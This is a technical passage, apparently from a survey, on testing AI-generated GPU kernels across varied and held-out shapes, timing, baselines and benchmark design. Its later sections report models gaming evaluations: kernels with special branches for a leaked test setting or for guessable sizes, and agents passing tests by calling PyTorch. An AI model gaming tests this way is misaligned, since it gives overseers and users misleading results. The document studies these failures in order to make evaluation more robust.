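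A tester can also set the tolerance from measured error. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, ran correct kernels many times, recorded the largest error in each passing test, and set the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For a 16-bit attention kernel, this gave a tolerance of 0.000023. The hand-picked tolerance had been 0.05, which is 2,184 times looser. With the measured tolerances, 82.4% of tests on faulty kernels failed, up from 73.2%, but false alarms also rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 tests of correct kernels.

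Detection improved most for the softmax kernels with padding mistakes, rising from 28% to 66% in 16-bit tests of one of them. The old tolerance for 16-bit softmax was 0.02, which is too loose for long rows. If a row holds 1,025 similar numbers, each correct result is about 0.001, so even an all-zero output would pass.

This method needs a correct kernel to measure, and it sets one tolerance for all shapes. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by running the reference twice on every test input, once at normal precision and once at 64-bit precision. It sets separate tolerances for absolute and relative error, each four times the 99th percentile of the differences between the two runs, with a small minimum for each. If the relative tolerance exceeds 0.001, it records the comparison as unresolved. The factor of four is a judgement, and the error of a correct kernel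 that adds numbers in a very different order could still exceed the tolerance. But for tests across many shapes this seems the best of the three methods, because the tolerance adjusts to each input.

### Wrong answers, crashes and rejections

A single pass rate would hide differences that matter to users:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | The 64-channel loop receives 96 channels |
| Crash or failed launch | A 16-byte load starts at a misaligned address |
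| Explicit rejection | A kernel limited to 32 rows receives 64 and names the limit |
| Not applicable | The reference can't run the input either |
| Unresolved | The reference is too imprecise to judge the output |

A kernel that explicitly rejects a shape fails the test only if that shape is inside the declared domain. Testers should therefore also try a few shapes just outside it, which the kernel ought to reject.

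Of Shah and Shrestha's 2,638 kernels, 1,043 had errors that would fail under any tolerance, so a strict tolerance does not explain those failures. Including kernels that rejected a new shape outright adds another 40.

Unresolved cases should be counted separately because these kernels often have defects. Li and colleagues could not reach a verdict on 147 of 716 kernels, for reasons including failed builds and imprecise references. Human reviewers examined 19 of the 147 and found defects of some kind in eight.

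Two precautions make the records more reliable. Each test should run in a new process, because after an illegal memory access every later GPU call in the same process may fail. The tester should also fill the output memory with NaN ("not a number") before the kernel runs, so that a row the kernel never writes shows up as NaN instead of a leftover correct answer.

### Shapes that expose particular mistakes

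The examples here assume tiles of 128:

| Shapes to include | Examples | Mistakes they can expose |
|---|---|---|
| One below and one above a tile multiple | 127, 129, 1,409 | Missing masks, wrong padding, a tile count rounded down |
| Primes | 37, 1,009, 4,003 | No code for leftover elements, alignment assumptions, operations that need a power of two |
| One | A batch of 1 | Code that drops or repeats a dimension of size one |
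| Zero, where allowed | A batch with no rows | A launch with no blocks, output left unwritten |
| Very long and thin | 1 × 65,536, 65,536 × 1 | Fixed buffers, one thread per column, limits on the grid |
| More than 2³¹ elements | 65,537 × 32,768 | Overflow in 32-bit indices |
| Non-contiguous layouts | A transposed matrix | Addresses that assume rows are stored one after another |

Dimensions of size zero occur in practice. For example, mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and some experts may receive no tokens. If a zero dimension leads a program to launch a grid with no blocks, CUDA reports an error. When K = 0 in a matrix multiplication, the output should be all zeros, but a kernel that returns early because there is nothing to add will leave old data in the output.

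Launching a kernel on a long, thin array can exceed the GPU's grid limits. An NVIDIA GPU accepts about two billion blocks along the first axis of a grid but only 65,535 along each of the other two. A kernel that gives every row its own block along the second axis therefore fails to launch when the array has more than 65,535 rows.

The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. If a kernel indexes the elements of a 65,536 × 32,768 array from zero, the last element has that index. With one more row, the index overflows and usually becomes negative, so the kernel accesses memory before the start of the array. Such an array takes up 4 GB even in 16-bit numbers, so it is practical to test only a few of these cases. For operations that treat rows independently, the reference needs to compute only some of the rows, including the last.

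Transposing a matrix usually leaves its data in place and changes only the strides, the distances in memory between neighbouring elements. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) has a transpose with rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but a kernel that ignores the strides reads the transpose as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). The dimensions are still correct, so a test that varies only shape would miss the mistake. Sarkar's generator varies the strides, but the Python program that passes the arrays on makes them contiguous first, so the kernels never received another layout.

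### How many random shapes

If a fraction p of the shapes in the domain fail, the probability that n independent random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, 20 draws find a failure 64% of the time, and 59 draws find one 95% of the time. Rarer failures need far more:

| Share of shapes that fail | Found by 8 draws | By 20 draws | By 59 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
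| 5% | 34% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

If a kernel passes on 59 random shapes, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of shapes, weighted by how often the generator draws them. A generator that picks lengths uniformly between 1 and 8,192 will pick a length of 128 or less only 1.6% of the time. Picking uniformly on a logarithmic scale raises this to about 54%.

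Random sizes are good at finding a missing mask but bad at finding mistakes at the edges of the domain. With tiles of 128, the mask matters at 127 of every 128 sizes, so a single random size has a 99% chance of needing it. But if a kernel accepts lengths from 128 to 8,192 and fails only at 8,192, then one of 8,065 lengths exposes the mistake, and 59 random draws have a 0.7% chance of including it. Testing the maximum length always finds this failure, so boundary shapes have to supplement the random ones.

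### Nine planted mistakes

Sarkar tried shape-aware testing on 24 kernels, of which 15 were correct and nine contained a planted mistake. Most were Triton kernels, and the rest were CPU stand-ins. The mistakes imitate errors that earlier work had documented in AI-written kernels. With 30 tests per kernel in each of two number formats, the procedure caught all nine faulty kernels and flagged none of the correct ones.

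The nine mistakes were not equally hard to find:

| Planted mistake | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Missing square root in RMSNorm | 30 of 30 |
| Missing square root in L2 normalisation | 30 of 30 |
| Wrong slope in leaky ReLU | 30 of 30 |
| Missing factor of 0.5 in GELU | 29 of 30 |
| Doubled input to the sigmoid in SiLU | 29 of 30 |
| Softmax padded with zeros | 13 of 30 |
| Another padding mistake in softmax | 10 of 30 |
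| Matrix multiplication that overwrites its total | Failed when K was above 1 |
| Attention without its scaling factor | Failed when the head size was 8 or more |

Only the last four kernels have errors that clearly depend on shape. The other five are wrong at almost every size, so a test at one shape should catch them if its tolerance and input values are reasonable. For instance, leaving the 0.5 out of GELU doubles every output. Sarkar reports that all nine kernels passed an ordinary fixed-shape check, but does not give the check's shape or tolerance. The four shape-dependent kernels are therefore good evidence for varying the shape, while the other five mainly show how weak a fixed-shape check can be.

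None of the 15 correct kernels triggered a false alarm, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 18%, a sample of 15 would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

Planting mistakes lets the tester know which kernels are wrong. But Sarkar chose both the mistakes and the shapes, so we can't infer from the perfect detection rate how many unfamiliar mistakes the procedure would catch. Audits of real kernels, like Shah and Shrestha's, are better for estimating how often language models make mistakes, though the tester can be less sure that every flagged kernel is wrong.

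Sarkar added a correct and a faulty version of a flash-attention kernel, then repeated the tests on five types of GPU, from an RTX 3060 to an H100. Each kernel got the same verdict on all five, so a cheap GPU may be enough for much of this testing.

### Small sizes and round sizes

A companion study compares ways of choosing inputs. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, ran ten faulty and 16 correct kernels eight times each with every method. Three of the methods differed only in the sizes they used:

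| Sizes | Failed tests, all faulty kernels | Failed tests, the two faulty softmax kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 7 | 62 of 80 | 8 of 8 and 5 of 8 |
| 128, 256 and 512 | 51 of 80 | 0 of 8 and 0 of 8 |
| A mixture of boundary and regular sizes | 57 of 80 | 2 of 8 and 3 of 8 |

None of the three produced a false alarm. The round sizes fill the tiles exactly, so they never exposed the softmax mistakes. Random whole numbers would nearly always have left a partial tile, so this result is a reason to avoid lists of round sizes, not random sampling.

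Small sizes also make padding mistakes easier to see. In the earlier example with three zeros, the extra zero from padding changed each softmax result from 1/3 to 1/4. With 1,023 zeros, the same mistake changes each result from 1/1,023 to 1/1,024, a difference of about one millionth.

But small sizes do not always catch more errors. The attention kernel without its scaling factor failed two of eight tests at the small sizes and four of eight with the mixture. The correct factor is 1 divided by the square root of the head size, so omitting it makes no difference at a head size of 1 and little at 3.

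Sarkar also tested extreme input values, including infinity and NaN. With these inputs, 99% of the tests on faulty kernels failed, but so did 94% of the tests on correct ones, because the checker counted any NaN in the output as an error even if the reference produced the same NaN. Gao and colleagues instead require NaN to appear in the same positions in the kernel's output and the reference output.

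### Mistakes that ordinary values hide

A kernel can be wrong at a tested shape and still pass if the random test values don't reveal the mistake. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer's archive that had passed random-value tests, and found that 600 (8.6%) were wrong at the same shapes.

One of these kernels should add up 64 numbers per column, but its loop stops one step early and adds only 32. The next operation is GELU, which turns any strongly negative number into almost zero. With the benchmark's usual inputs, the full sum and the half sum are both strongly negative, so the final outputs hardly differ. In a simulation of 400,000 output values, the largest error was 0.0005, well within the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01. A test with more positive inputs would expose the bug.

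Biberstein and colleagues find such mistakes without choosing input values. They pick one position in the output, derive a formula for it from each program, and use an automated solver to check whether any input makes the two formulas differ. By checking every position, they proved 1,646 kernels correct, apart from rounding error. Each proof covers one shape, so a tester still has to decide which shapes to check.

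Testers can check their procedure by running it on a kernel that they know works at only one shape. Li and colleagues ran 12 deliberately faulty kernels through their correctness tests and caught 10. One of the two they missed was specialised to a particular shape. Their tests vary the shape, but never ran this kernel on an input where it failed. Shah and Shrestha included a shape-specialised kernel among 19 broken ones, and their verifier rejected all 19.

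### AMD's held-out module

AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) documents a tool for running such tests on the results of AgentKernelArena, the benchmark by Younesian and colleagues. The user has to start it by hand after an optimisation run has finished. It works in three stages:

1. A coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Cursor) generates new shapes for each task. The tool saves them in a folder that Git ignores, so that nobody publishes them by accident.
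2. The tool makes one copy of the task with the original kernel and another with the optimised kernel, and inserts the same new shapes into both.
3. It runs both copies and records whether each one passed.

Where the tool inserts the shapes depends on the type of task:

| Task type | Source of the tasks | Where the new shapes go |
|---|---|---|
| Triton-to-Triton | vLLM | The list of shapes in the task's test script |
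| Triton-to-Triton | ROCmBench | The parameter lists of the individual tests |
| HIP-to-HIP and PyTorch-to-HIP | GPU MODE | The function that creates the inputs |

There are four possible outcomes: both kernels pass, both fail, only the original passes, or only the optimised kernel passes. A kernel that rejects a shape with a clear message and one that returns wrong numbers both count as failures, so the user has to look at the error output to tell them apart.

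In the published study, Younesian and colleagues used eight configurations per task. Eight random draws would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a mistake that affects 5% of shapes. Deliberately varied shapes should do better, but the agent that wrote them worked from the original kernel and its tests, so it had no particular reason to try 49 rows if, for example, an optimised kernel had a new limit of 48.

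### CANN Bench

Gao and colleagues built varied test cases into their benchmark, CANN Bench, which has 20 public cases for each of its 53 operators, or 1,060 in total. The design also includes 80 hidden cases per operator for a leaderboard that was still in preparation when they published the benchmark in July 2026.

Inputs in the public cases must have between one and five dimensions. For each operator, no two cases may share a total number of elements, a combination of attributes or a range of values. In at least half of the cases, the innermost dimension of at least one input must not be a multiple of 512 bytes, which is 256 numbers in a 16-bit format. Transfers on the Ascend chip are fastest at multiples of 512 bytes, so these cases test the code that handles leftover data.

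Gao and colleagues favour primes among these unaligned sizes, giving 1,009, 1,021, 1,537, 4,097 and 1,000,003 as examples. Two of these are not prime (1,537 is 29 × 53 and 4,097 is 17 × 241), but both are still useful because each is one more than a multiple of 512.

Each benchmark case has roughly one million to 300 million input elements in total. The benchmark therefore omits empty and very small arrays, as well as inputs large enough to overflow a 32-bit index, which would need about seven times as many elements as the largest case.

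CANN Bench also scores kernels more leniently than KernelGenBench, where one wrong case fails the kernel. It gives 20% of the score for compiling and awards the rest case by case, with 30% for correctness and up to 50% for speed. A kernel that matches the baseline's speed gets half of the speed marks, so it scores 75 out of 100 on the 20 public cases if all are correct and 47.5 if ten are wrong. Partial credit gives a search loop something to improve on, but anyone deciding whether to use the kernel needs to know which cases failed.

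## Testing whether the speedup carries over

Correctness tests don't measure running time, so a kernel can pass them at several sizes and still lose its speedup at others, as Lange and colleagues found. It can even run slower than the code it replaces, as several of Gallego's winning kernels did. Gallego recommends that held-out tests check each kernel's output and also time it against the seed.

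### The held-out speedup

The test needs three numbers:

measured speedup M = geometric mean of the speedups on the measured shapes

held-out speedup H = geometric mean of the speedups on the held-out shapes

carry-over ratio = H ÷ M

H shows whether the kernel is worth using on new shapes, and the ratio shows how far the measured result overstated its value. Some made-up kernels show why a tester should report both:

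| M | H | Ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | Still a large gain |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | The whole gain has gone |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A slowdown |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | There was no gain to lose |

A kernel that just calls PyTorch gets a perfect ratio. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* that coding agents passed many of their correctness tests by calling PyTorch to do the work.

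The ratio is also lower for a kernel whose speedup drops from 10 to 5 than for one whose speedup drops from 1.2 to 1.0, although only the second has lost everything it gained. Measuring the gain on a logarithmic scale fixes this. The share that carries over is then ln H ÷ ln M, which is 0.70 for the first kernel and zero for the second.

### A baseline for every shape

The tester has to time the baseline at every held-out shape, because the baseline's efficiency changes with shape too. The baseline should also be the fastest implementation available at that shape. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an attention kernel that a coding agent called KernelSeek wrote for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The kernel was 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, but only 1.07 times as fast as the best existing implementation. For some operations, PyTorch's compiler is a much faster baseline than ordinary PyTorch.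 Agarwal and colleagues found that it cut the time of an embedding lookup from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds.

Baselines also improve. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the March and July 2026 releases of the serving engine vLLM on NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Throughput rose by only 7% for the typical model, but 2.8-fold for gpt-oss-120b. A speedup over the March release could therefore be a slowdown against the July one, so a test report should state the baseline's version.

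### Repeated timing and a noise threshold

A single timing is unreliable. Gallego runs each kernel three times to warm up and takes the median of 10 timed runs, then repeats the procedure twice and keeps the median of the three results. Oliaro and colleagues use 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and clear the cache between runs. They also report the median, which a few unusually slow runs hardly affect.

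Timing mistakes can create false speedups or hide real ones. When Agarwal and colleagues re-timed their results cleanly, three claimed speedups disappeared. They also wrongly retracted a real speedup because their timing loop paused between runs, which let the GPU's clock speed drop.

A tester can time the baseline against itself to find out how large a difference must be to stand out from measurement noise. If 95% of the resulting ratios fall between 0.96 and 1.04, a speedup of 1.03 is indistinguishable from none. Each comparison should start a new process with an empty compilation cache, because the compiler may make different choices each time it runs. Oliaro and colleagues calibrate their correctness thresholds this way.

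The threshold should depend on the shape, because short runs are usually noisier. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, KernelSeek's speedups at individual configurations typically varied by 1% between repeats, but by as much as 6%. Gallego's fixed threshold of 1.05 is too low for the noisy heat-flow task.

Testing more shapes makes a false alarm more likely. With 50 shapes and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% if the errors are independent. Timing the flagged shapes again removes most false alarms.

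Noise also inflates M, because the search keeps whichever candidate looks fastest. If 20 candidates are all as fast as the baseline and the timings have a standard deviation of 2%, the best will appear about 3.7% faster on average. That gain will vanish on held-out shapes, but it would also vanish on the measured shapes if the tester timed the winner again. The tester should therefore re-time the winner on the measured shapes before calculating the ratio.

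A stricter acceptance test during the search helps only if its actual error rate matches the intended one. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), which describes an entry in a contest for a new AI chip, reports that the loop's test accepted candidates with no real gain more often than the intended 5%.

### The worst shape as well as the mean

*AVO* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that scored attention kernels on four sequence lengths, each with and without a causal mask (which stops a token from attending to later ones). The resulting kernels then ran on a much wider grid of 80 configurations, with batch sizes from 1 to 16 and sequences of up to 131,072 tokens:

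| Type of attention | Baseline | Mean gain | Configurations where it was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | NVIDIA's cuDNN | 10.0% | 68 of 80 |
| Multi-head | FlashAttention-4 | 3.0% | 74 of 80 |
| Grouped-query | NVIDIA's cuDNN | 7.1% | 75 of 80 |
| Grouped-query | FlashAttention-4 | 2.5% | 68 of 80 |

This is good evidence that a search on a few shapes can produce gains that mostly carry over. The multi-head kernel had a larger mean gain over cuDNN than over FlashAttention-4, but it beat FlashAttention-4 on more configurations, so a larger mean gain does not imply more wins. Neither figure measures how large the losses are, so a tester also needs the lowest speedup at any shape.

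An overall speedup can hide slow configurations. In KernelSeek's first session on Hopper, the final kernel ran at 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 overall across 26 configurations. It was at least as fast on 22 of them, but ran at 0.87 times the baseline's speed on the worst. The overall figure had started at 0.009 because the kernel sent some configurations to a very slow fallback. The score included those configurations, so the agent had a reason to fix them. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform kept its slow general path, which was used for sizes the benchmark didn't measure.

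### Shapes with no room for improvement

A speedup can also shrink because the baseline is already close to the hardware limit. If the baseline reaches a fraction f of the roofline limit at some shape, no kernel can achieve a speedup above 1/f there. In Gallego's wave-equation task, the baseline reaches 97% of the limit, so no kernel could gain more than about 3%.

Agarwal and colleagues apply this check to the step that updates a 14-billion-parameter model's weights during training. The step has to move 6 bytes for each of 14.7 billion parameters, or 88 GB, which takes 59 milliseconds at a realistic bandwidth of about 1.5 TB per second. The existing code took 56 milliseconds, so a faster kernel for the same step is not a realistic goal.

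Gao and colleagues grade each test case against both a PyTorch baseline and a calculated hardware limit. A tester can combine the two in a simple measure:

share of headroom used = (baseline time − kernel time) ÷ (baseline time − minimum time)

Suppose a kernel raises performance from 30% to 60% of the limit on the measured shapes, and from 90% to 95% on the held-out ones. The speedup falls from 2 to 1.06, mostly because the baseline was already close to the limit on the held-out shapes. The kernel achieved 71% of the possible time savings on the measured shapes and 53% on the held-out ones, so comparing speedups alone would exaggerate the overfitting.

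The check is more reliable when the baseline is near the limit. A baseline at 30% of the limit may have plenty of room for improvement, or the operation may be slowed by something the roofline model leaves out.

### A kernel that breaks even

Whether a mixed result is worth having depends on how much time each shape takes. Suppose a kernel is three times as fast as the baseline on shapes that account for 60% of the baseline's running time, and half as fast on the rest:

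| Shapes | Baseline time | Speedup | New time | New time with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second group | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The kernel saves 0.4 of the baseline's total time on one group of shapes and loses 0.4 on the other, so the user gains nothing overall. A guard that sends the second group to the baseline reduces the total to 0.6, an overall speedup of 1.67. The developer needs the timings for each shape to set up that guard.

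The geometric mean hides the problem. Even with the same 60:40 weights, it is 3^0.6 × 0.5^0.4, or about 1.47. The correct overall figure is

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

where each w is a shape's share of the baseline's running time and each s is the speedup there.

In this example, a kernel that ran at less than 0.4 times the baseline's speed on the second group would be slower overall even if the first group took no time. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform has speedups of 2.95 and 0.23, so the sizes on which it is fast would have to account for about 84% of the baseline's time for it to break even.

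### Which shapes should count

Giving every shape in the declared domain equal weight makes sense for a library kernel whose future users are unknown. A company that runs one service can weight shapes by its own traffic instead. The weights should be each shape's share of running time, not its share of calls. If nine calls in ten take 10 microseconds each and the tenth takes 910, the tenth accounts for 91% of the time.

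Yang and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, took this approach for a benchmark of 30 operators and 440 shapes. They recorded the work of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators and weighted each operator by its share of GPU time. The result is very different from counting shapes equally:

| Operator | Share of the 440 shapes | Weight by GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Unified attention | 5.7% | 36.1% |
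| Paged attention for decoding | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| RMSNorm | 12.7% | 2.5% |

Traffic weights go out of date when users send longer documents or the company adopts a new model, and they leave out shapes that have not occurred yet. The most useful report therefore lists the time at each shape, so that readers can apply their own weights. It should also give the worst case over the whole domain.

Oliaro and colleagues try to cover both typical and extreme shapes. They ran 11 models on real requests, which produced 12.4 million calls with about 87,700 distinct cases. For each operator they kept at most five cases, starting with the smallest, median and largest and then adding the most frequent, for a total of 582. Half of the operators had no more than seven distinct cases, but operators whose input grows with the number of tokens had thousands, so five is a very small sample for them.

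Input values can matter too, because they sometimes determine the sizes of the computations inside an operation. In a mixture-of-experts layer, they determine how many tokens each expert receives. Oliaro and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even split, to measure how unevenly one such layer distributed tokens across 128 experts. The coefficient was 0.34 for real chat requests, 0.23 for random arrays and 0.48 for random tokens. A test with the right input shape but random contents would therefore time the experts on the wrong batch sizes.

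### Serving traces and live substitution

FlashInfer-Bench takes its shapes from recorded serving traces. Xing and colleagues presented a version at MLSys 2026 that covers four models, with 79 definitions and 2,474 workloads. It includes full arrays where their values affect speed or correctness, and only the shapes otherwise.

Because Xing and colleagues remove near-duplicates, the benchmark has realistic shapes but doesn't reflect how often each one occurs. Its main score is the share of workloads on which a kernel is correct and beats the baseline by more than a chosen factor, so a rare batch size counts as much as a common one.

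Xing and colleagues also tested whether differences in kernel speed show up in a running engine. They used the substitution tool described earlier to replace one normalisation kernel in an engine serving Llama-3.1-8B. With 64 requests at a time, the results were:

| Kernel | Time per call | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer's own | 11.2 µs | 934 ms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 16.0 µs | 939 ms |
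| GPT-5's | 24.7 µs | 1,055 ms |

Xing and colleagues conclude in their January preprint that kernel efficiency translates directly into efficiency for the whole system. The kernels rank in the same order by time per call and time per request, but the differences are not proportional. Compared with the kernel it replaced, GPT-5's kernel added 13.5 microseconds per call and 121 milliseconds per request, while Gemini's added 4.8 microseconds and only 5 milliseconds. The preprint nevertheless describes Gemini's kernel as faster than the one it replaced. The experiment shows that a slower kernel can slow down an engine, but it includes no case of a faster kernel speeding one up.

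### From fast kernels to whole models

Oliaro and colleagues ran a much larger substitution test for FastKernels (first posted in May 2026, later revised). Five AI agents spent 6,900 hours optimising 133 operators, ranging from single operations to complete layers. Four of the agents achieved geometric mean speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times over production kernels, depending on the type of operator. The researchers then put each agent's winning kernels into the 11 models and ran real requests.

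Each agent had two sets of winners, which makes 110 combinations of set and model. Only 22 (20%) ran correctly without changes. In the others, Oliaro and colleagues removed faulty kernels until the model worked, if it ever did. With the remaining kernels, the end-to-end speedups were between 0.96× and 1.25×.

They identified a cause for 245 of the removals:

| What went wrong | Removals | Connection with shape |
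|---|---|---|
| Crashed while the engine was running | 127 | Attributed to shapes the kernel tests had not used |
| Broke the engine's compilation | 84 | Some cases |
| Gave wrong output | 27 | Unknown |
| Hung or failed to import | 7 | Unknown or none |

Shape failures were therefore probably the largest group, at about half. Some compilation failures were also shape failures, because the kernel fixed a batch size that has to vary. Others were interface faults that would happen at any shape, because the kernel called C++ code that PyTorch's compiler can't analyse. The counts are for pairs of kernels and models, so a faulty kernel that several models use appears several times.

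Of 71 winning layer kernels, 26 gave wrong results when the agent's own lower-level kernels replaced the production ones inside them. Testing each kernel by itself, at any number of shapes, would not have revealed these errors.

An agent called AKO achieved a speedup of 6.6 on layers in isolation and 1.25 on whole models. The difference doesn't measure how much of the speedup carried over, because a kernel speeds up only its own share of a model's running time. If a kernel kept its speedup of 6.6 and accounted for 24% of the running time, the model would run 1.25 times as fast. Complete layers often account for more than 24%, so other losses probably contributed too. In AKO's better set, for example, only 122 of the 201 kernels it tried to install across the 11 models were kept.

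A tester can separate these causes in three steps:

1. Time the kernel by itself on shapes recorded from the engine. A lower speedup than in the benchmark means that it did not carry over to those shapes.
2. Measure the operation's share of the engine's running time with the baseline kernel, and calculate the overall speedup that the new kernel should produce.
3. Install the kernel and measure the actual speedup. If it is clearly below the calculated one, the loss comes from integration, such as extra copying or a compiler optimisation that no longer works.

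Skipping the last step can rank the wrong agent first. Claude Code's layer kernels had a mean speedup of 4.74x, compared with 3.05x for KDA, a system that adds planning and review to the same Claude model. But after some kernels were removed, KDA's could run correctly in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six.

### How much of the running time kernels can reach

In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of running time that generated kernels could realistically improve. They profiled seven workloads and counted normalisation, softmax, embedding lookups and similar operations as addressable. They treated large matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention as already optimal, because existing libraries handle them well. Four of the seven show the range:

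| Workload | Addressable share | Speedup if that share took no time | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model | 8.9% | 1.10 | 1.32% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model | 16.8% | 1.20 | 2.49% |
| ResNet-50, an image model | 46.1% | 1.86 | Not given |
| DLRM, a recommender | 58.2% | 2.39 | 8.63% |

The projected saving is the addressable share, times the fraction of operations for which the AI found a faster kernel, times the fraction of time saved on each. For the recommender, that is 0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.63%. The last two factors come from measurements on 12 recommender operations written for the purpose.

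The figures for the language models also appear to use the recommender's success rate and speedup. With the lower values Agarwal and colleagues measured on KernelBench, the savings would be 0.6% and 1.2%, which fits their summary of roughly 1% for transformers.

Each profile covers only one batch size and input shape on one type of GPU. An operation's share of the running time changes with the shape, so a tester should measure that share on the same workload that supplies the weights for the speed test.

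The assumption that attention and matrix multiplication are already optimal also looks too strong. Su and colleagues' matrix kernels ran faster on average than NVIDIA's auto-tuned library, and the kernels in *AVO* and *Ask, Don't Equip* ran faster than the leading attention libraries. If attention takes 36% of GPU time, as in Yang and colleagues' weights, a 1.07x speedup on attention alone saves about 2.4% of total GPU time, roughly as much as Agarwal and colleagues project for all the addressable operations in the 14-billion-parameter model.

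## Choosing test shapes the optimiser cannot anticipate

A held-out test works only if the optimiser doesn't know the shapes in advance. It can learn them if the task description names them, if they are easy to guess, or if the tester reuses them after returning a score. The optimiser can then write special code for those shapes, and the kernel may pass without being any better on the rest of the declared domain.

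### Naming the held-out setting

The descriptions of three of Gallego's cryptographic tasks mistakenly named the held-out setting: a hash mode in the hashing task, a modulus in the lattice-based encryption task and the length of each value in the hash-chain task. To measure the effect, Gallego ran nine new searches with the original descriptions and nine with the setting removed from everything the models saw, without changing the tests.

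| Task | Model | Held-out speedup, setting named | Held-out speedup, setting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Hashing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30 (special code) | 11.01 |
| Hashing | GPT-5.5 | 10.49 (special code) | 10.53 |
| Lattice encryption | Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Lattice encryption | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Lattice encryption | GPT-5.5 | 2.31 (special code) | 0.68 |
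| Hash chain | Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| Hash chain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33 (special code) | 20.32 |
| Hash chain | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79 (special code) |

Four of the nine winning kernels had a branch written for the setting when it was named. All four branches disappeared when Gallego removed the setting. The number of kernels that passed the held-out test hardly changed, from 7 of 9 to 8 of 9.

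The largest loss was in GPT-5.5's lattice kernel, whose held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 while its measured speedup rose from 1.90 to 2.95. This is what we would expect if GPT-5.5 optimised only for the one modulus it could still see. Gallego concludes that the leak had been hiding a failure to generalise. But on the same task, the other two models' kernels went from failing to passing when the other modulus was hidden, and hiding it is not a plausible reason for them to improve. Each cell had only one search, so luck could explain any of the three changes.

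The counts are also too small to tell whether naming the setting makes special code more common. Five of the nine pairs changed, four of them in the expected direction. If the description made no difference, at least four of five changes would still go in the same direction, expected or not, with probability 3/8.

The code is better evidence. GPT-5.5's branch checked for the modulus 8,380,417, and Gemini's hashing branch checked for the exact combination of lengths in the description. Neither branch appeared in any search without the hint. So the experiment shows that models will use a leaked test setting, but not how often or how much it inflates their results. None of the three settings was an ordinary array size, though there is no obvious reason why leaking one would be safer.

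Removing a held-out length from the description does not always stop a model from anticipating it. GPT-5.5's last kernel in the table had code for 32-byte values, the held-out length, although the description no longer mentioned it. A well-known signature scheme uses that length, so GPT-5.5 could have supplied it from general knowledge. The guess did no harm here, because the kernel also had well-tuned code for the other lengths it listed.

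### Sizes that are easy to guess

An enumerable axis is a setting whose possible values are few or predictable enough for a program to list. The modulus in standard encryption schemes is an example. An unpredictable axis has so many plausible values that any list short enough to write into a kernel covers only a tiny share of them.

Testers often use powers of two for sizes, which an optimiser can enumerate. There are only 14 from 1 to 8,192, and a kernel can easily have a branch for each. An optimiser can also infer the pattern from the measured shapes. After 32, 64 and 128, the obvious guess is 256, which was the held-out size in Gallego's Fourier transform task. Veit says that AMD's matrix multiplication kernels are correct at the benchmarked shapes, which are square powers of two, and less predictable elsewhere, but he gives no measurements.

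Gallego's held-out grids for fluid flow and the Ising model had sides of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two. GPT-5.5's kernels for both tasks had fast branches for measured power-of-two sizes. The held-out sizes matched none of these branches, so the kernels lost their speedups. Gallego writes that the test caught the kernels only because the held-out sizes were not powers of two. This seems too strong for the Ising kernel, because its branches checked for exactly 256, 1,024 and 2,048, so a grid with sides of 512 would also have matched none of them. Testing a size that is not a power of two matters more when a kernel has one fast path for every power of two, or when the model has added branches for other likely sizes.

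Avoiding powers of two is not enough. In the sampling task, where the measured dimensions were 8, 16 and 32, GPT-5.5 wrote a special copy of its kernel for the held-out dimension of 24. Gallego reports no leak in that task, so GPT-5.5 probably guessed 24, the only other multiple of 8 up to 32. A dimension of 1,536 also can't reveal a missing mask in a kernel that uses tiles of 128, because it is 12 × 128 and fills the tiles exactly.

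Some declared domains are short lists, such as the head sizes 64, 128 and 256 for an attention kernel. The tester can try them all, so there is no point in keeping them secret.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* reports that language models optimise less reliably for atypical input shapes. A low speedup at 1,537 may therefore mean that the model would have struggled with that size even if it had been told to optimise for it. A second search that includes 1,537 among the measured shapes would help to distinguish this from overfitting.

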